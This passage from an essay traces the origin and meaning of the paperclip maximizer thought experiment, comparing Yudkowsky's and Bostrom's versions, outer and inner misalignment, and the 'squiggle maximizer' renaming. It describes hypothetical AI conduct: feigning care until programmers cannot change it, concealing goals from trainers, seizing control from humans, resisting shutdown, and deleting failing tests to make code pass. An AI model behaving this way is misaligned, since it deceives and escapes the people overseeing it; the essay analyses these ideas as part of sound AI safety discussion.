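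But Clippy and Bostrom's AI fail for different reasons. Clippy didn't know what its users wanted, so better guesses might have made it a better assistant. A superintelligence could know what people wanted and still pursue the goal in its code. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," Bostrom writes in a passage that IEET quotes from the book. It might take an interest in what its programmers meant only so that it could pretend to care until they could no longer change it, so a better understanding of people would make the problem worse.

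The paperclip maximizer's failure would also be harder to notice in time. In the example Bostrom gave Ford, the factory owner is very pleased at first, because the AI runs the factory better as it gets smarter. The owner has no reason to complain until the AI realizes that it could make more paperclips by taking control away from humans, and on Bostrom's account there would be no second try. Clippy irritated people from the start, and Microsoft had several versions of Office in which to do something about it.

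## What was the paperclip example meant to teach, and who thought of it?

People disagree about who thought of the paperclip maximizer and what it teaches. Yudkowsky believes that he thought of it first and that the popular version teaches the wrong lesson. Bostrom published the earliest known account of what such a machine would do. Both men use it to argue that a very capable AI could pursue a worthless goal and ruin the world to achieve it, but their versions differ on how the AI would acquire that goal.

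### The record from 2003

The earliest known mention is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for future technology argued about AI. He described a class of hostile AIs as "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips." He added that this seems stupid to humans only because they judge it with all of their moral equipment. He did not explain the paperclips or present them as a new idea. Readers of the list may have seen the example before, or he may have picked the first dull object that came to mind.

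Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and it was on his website by 5 August, less than five months after Yudkowsky's message. Authors usually finish conference papers well in advance, so Bostrom could have written his two sentences before the message or after it. He cites Yudkowsky's work twice in six pages, once for an experiment in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked people into letting it out, and once on making friendliness a machine's top goal, but he credits nobody for the paperclips. He would probably have cited Yudkowsky again if he had knowingly borrowed the example, though he might not have thought it needed a citation.

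Yudkowsky made his claim in 2018 on Sam Harris's podcast. The transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. When Harris asked whether the thought experiment came from Bostrom, Yudkowsky replied, "As far as I know, it's me," and then, "It could still be Bostrom." He said somebody had searched the archive of the mailing list where he thought the idea had started, and he was the first person there to mention paperclips.

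In February 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find his original message, which he thought he had sent to either Extropians or SL4, a list he had founded. He remembered writing about losing control of an AI's utility function, which measures how much the AI values each outcome, so that tiny molecules shaped like paperclips turned out to satisfy it most efficiently. The known passage from March 2003 mentions neither molecules nor a loss of control, so it is probably not the message he remembered.

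There is no sign that anyone has collected the reward. A LessWrong user had an AI model search both archives, and it found nothing earlier than March 2003. But the model dated the first discussion of paperclips on SL4 to June 2004, missing a message Yudkowsky had sent there in February 2004. It could also have missed a message from before March 2003 on either list.

Editors of LessWrong's wiki first credited the example to Bostrom, then to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky in about 2003, and finally to Yudkowsky's message to Extropians. A conversation would explain why paperclips appeared in both men's writing within a few months, but not which of them had suggested the example. They could also have thought of it independently, because paperclips are an easy choice for anyone who wants a pointless goal.

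### A quotation with the wrong date

People often credit the 2003 paper with a passage that begins "Suppose we have an AI whose only goal". In it, Bostrom explains that an AI built only to make paper clips would prefer a world without humans, because humans might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms it could use. The online text of the paper does not include this passage or mention an off switch or human atoms. That text is a slightly revised version of the printed paper, so the printed version might include the passage, but another source is much more likely.

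In *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Miles asked Bostrom why a superintelligent AI would try to acquire resources, and Bostrom answered with the passage word for word. The interview is undated, but Miles calls *Superintelligence* Bostrom's new book and says Google bought the AI company DeepMind earlier that year, so it must be from 2014. Bostrom seems to have used the line more than once. The NZ Herald quotes him telling an audience in Santa Fe about an AI with the same "only goal" and a "bubble of paper clips spreading through the universe."

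The wrong date makes the example look more complete in 2003 than it was. In the paper, the machine defends its goal and builds factories, but Bostrom does not explain why making paperclips would give it a reason to get rid of people. The passage also starts with the goal already in place, so it does not show whether somebody asked for paperclips or the AI acquired the goal by accident.

### Two ways to end up with paperclips

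Researchers now distinguish outer misalignment, in which the designers give an AI the wrong goal, from inner misalignment, in which training leaves it with a different goal from the one they aimed for.

A LessWrong post, *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, illustrates both with a man named John and his superintelligent AI. In the usual story, John asks for as many paperclips as the AI can get. The AI empties his bank account, trades Bitcoin, opens factories and eventually turns the Eiffel Tower and the stars into paperclips. This is outer misalignment because John asked for the wrong thing.

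In the other story, John asks for ten paperclips, or for a vacation in Bali, and the AI makes mountains of paperclips anyway, because some quirk of its design and training data has left it with the goal of making them. More careful wording might save John in the first story but not in the second. The post criticizes the usual story for making AI look like an evil genie that would be harmless if people phrased their wishes well.

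Yudkowsky says he meant the second kind of failure. He told Harris he was answering someone who thought humans should not constrain minds smarter than their own, because whatever those minds created would be worthwhile. Yudkowsky sympathized with the feeling but thought it rested on a factual mistake about what happens when a random AI becomes much more powerful. He feared it would have a "randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip.

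Yudkowsky thinks people who retold the story turned it into one about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe. He objects that the first artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad abilities like a human's, will come from a laboratory that is trying to build one, just as the first airplane did not assemble itself in a junk heap. He also says the people in that laboratory will not be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. He compares the factory version to a Hollywood plot that only works if somebody is stupid. He argues that the real difficulty is technical, because nobody knows how to give an AI a particular goal and make sure that it keeps that goal and acts on it. By October 2022 he was calling the lesson of the popular version "false and not valuable" on Twitter.

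His complaint fits the factory in Bostrom's 2014 book better than it fits the 2003 paper, where nobody asks for paperclips. In the paper, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the machine's goal system, which could cover either kind of failure. Still, Bostrom's warning about wishes suggests that he was thinking of a badly chosen goal, as does his advice to build a superintelligence with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal. Such a machine has whatever goal its designers write down, so the obvious mistake is to write down a bad one. Bostrom similarly told Ford that the example stands for cases in which people ask a system to do one thing and it eventually goes beyond their control.

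Yudkowsky's early messages do not separate the two failures cleanly either. In the February 2004 SL4 message *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, Yudkowsky (2004) replied to Keith Henson, who had suggested that a paperclip-making AI might start to think about what paperclips are for and switch to plastic clips, report covers or magnetic media. Yudkowsky answered, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" and added that anyone who wanted something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course." This is advice to a person choosing a goal for a machine. He made the remark in passing, in an argument about how distant copies of an AI could coordinate, so it does not refute his memory of what he had meant. But it shows that he sometimes used the example in the way he later complained about.

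### From paperclips to squiggles

LessWrong's wiki has adopted Yudkowsky's account. Its article on the thought experiment is now titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* and defines the machine as one that values something nearly worthless to humans, such as molecular squiggles in the shape of paperclips. An earlier draft of the article's historical note described inner misalignment as "the originally intended lesson". An editor changed this to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" that it was, which is all the evidence supports.

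The squiggles are tiny because an AI that scores one point for each object of the right kind gets the most points from its material by making the smallest objects that count. Yudkowsky regards the size as a plausible guess that his argument does not depend on, and says that giant mechanical clocks would do as well. His argument does require the objects to be worthless even to somebody with very broad sympathies. Asked how likely squiggles were, he guessed that one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on them, but said this could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

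Another of his examples shows how training might lead there. Suppose designers want people to be happy, so they train a neural network to recognize smiling faces and build an AI that brings about whatever the network recognizes. Yudkowsky asked whether the network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. If it did, a powerful AI could fill the galaxy with tiny smileys, which take far less matter than people do. The AI Bostrom imagined produces the smiles its programmers specified by paralyzing human faces into grins, but this one would produce something they never considered.

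Bill Hibbard, whose proposals Yudkowsky was criticizing, objects in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky confuses reinforcement learning with one particular kind of neural network. Hibbard describes reinforcement learning as a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means. He is right that the framework does not require that kind of network, but any system that learns what a smile is from examples could learn to count the wrong things as smiles.

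Another, more general argument for squiggles is based on simplicity. Intelligence depends partly on finding compact descriptions of the world, so a more intelligent AI might also represent its goals more compactly. The simplest goals may be those that add up the value of many small, separate things and apply everywhere. Training would normally punish an AI for pursuing such a goal. But an AI that concealed its goal and behaved well would earn the same reward whatever the goal was, so the goal could become simpler. Each step is speculative, and the last assumes that the AI is already deceiving its trainers.

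Several LessWrong readers objected to the new name. They argued that an AI that makes real paperclips because somebody asked for them is a different idea from one that makes squiggles nobody asked for, and that neither idea is a corrupted form of the other. One commenter wrote that a shared origin was "just etymology" and did not determine what the words mean now.

This objection is sound no matter who sent the first message. The wiki article shows how badly the new name fits the older idea. Most of its text still describes an AI that makes paperclips, and it quotes Bostrom's line about turning the Earth and then space into factories. Another of its examples, an AI that eliminates cancer by vaporizing everybody, is a case of giving a machine the wrong goal. The posts listed under the squiggle maximizer include one about the game *Universal Paperclips* and one about a Halloween costume.

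A trained model could also fail in a way that fits neither version neatly. Suppose a company trains a model to write sound software, then asks it to make a program pass its tests. If the model deletes the tests that fail, it has done what it was literally asked to do, which resembles the factory version more than the squiggles. But a better-worded request would not fully fix the problem, because training was supposed to have taught the model not to take such shortcuts, and Yudkowsky would have a point there. The deleted tests also would not show that the model was hiding a goal of its own.

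### Does the silliness help?

For some purposes, it does not matter how the AI got its goal. Yudkowsky still uses literal paperclips as a teaching example. A LessWrong Wiki page he co-wrote defines the machine's utility as the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, so one paperclip lasting ten years counts as much as ten lasting a year each. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he used the machine to explain instrumental convergence. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs would not be "automatically nice" but found some of the other claims on Yudkowsky's list too full of jargon to judge.

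The example is also easy to remember and repeat, which is why people use it with newcomers. TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), an explainer from a company that trains data professionals, says the example has influenced AI safety research more than almost any other single idea. It also clarifies that nobody is expected to build a machine that literally wants paperclips.

Critics think that many people never get as far as that explanation. They hear about a machine that no sensible person would build, correctly conclude that nobody will build it, and then wrongly infer that advanced AI is safe. A goal such as maximizing human happiness would be a more believable mistake. One of the usual reasons for choosing paperclips is that nobody is likely to build the machine, but these critics consider that a flaw in the example. People who defend the factory version reply that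 it is useful because it correctly teaches that a powerful system that does exactly what it is told will exploit any gap between the instruction and what people wanted, even when the instruction sounds sensible.

Yudkowsky told Harris that people tend to doubt different parts of the story. Those who respect intelligence can believe in a very powerful AI but can't see why it would bother with paperclips. Those who think of computers as lifeless machines that follow orders can believe one would make paperclips but not that it would be powerful. Harris recalled that an earlier guest, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, had said he would unplug or shoot an AI that made too many paperclips.

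Yudkowsky has a second thought experiment for the first group. Suppose a visitor from another dimension offered humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it made. People would become very good at making paperclips. They would still grow food and do research, because production would depend on both, and they would defend themselves against anyone who tried to stop them. None of this would make them less intelligent. Yudkowsky argues that a machine whose final goal was making paperclips could do all the same things without payment, by repeatedly working out which action leads to the most paperclips and taking it.

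His answer shows that a machine with a silly goal need not be incompetent, but it does not address the separate worry that paperclips are too dull to be a fair example. One LessWrong commenter groups them with tires and bank statements, and points out that an AI devoted to making music would be another matter. Yudkowsky deliberately chose an object with no value because he was answering somebody who trusted a superintelligence to create something worthwhile. But that choice assumes the answer to the question they were arguing about. The example is vivid for people who already expect an AI's goals to be worthless, but it gives people who expect something stranger and better no reason to change their minds.
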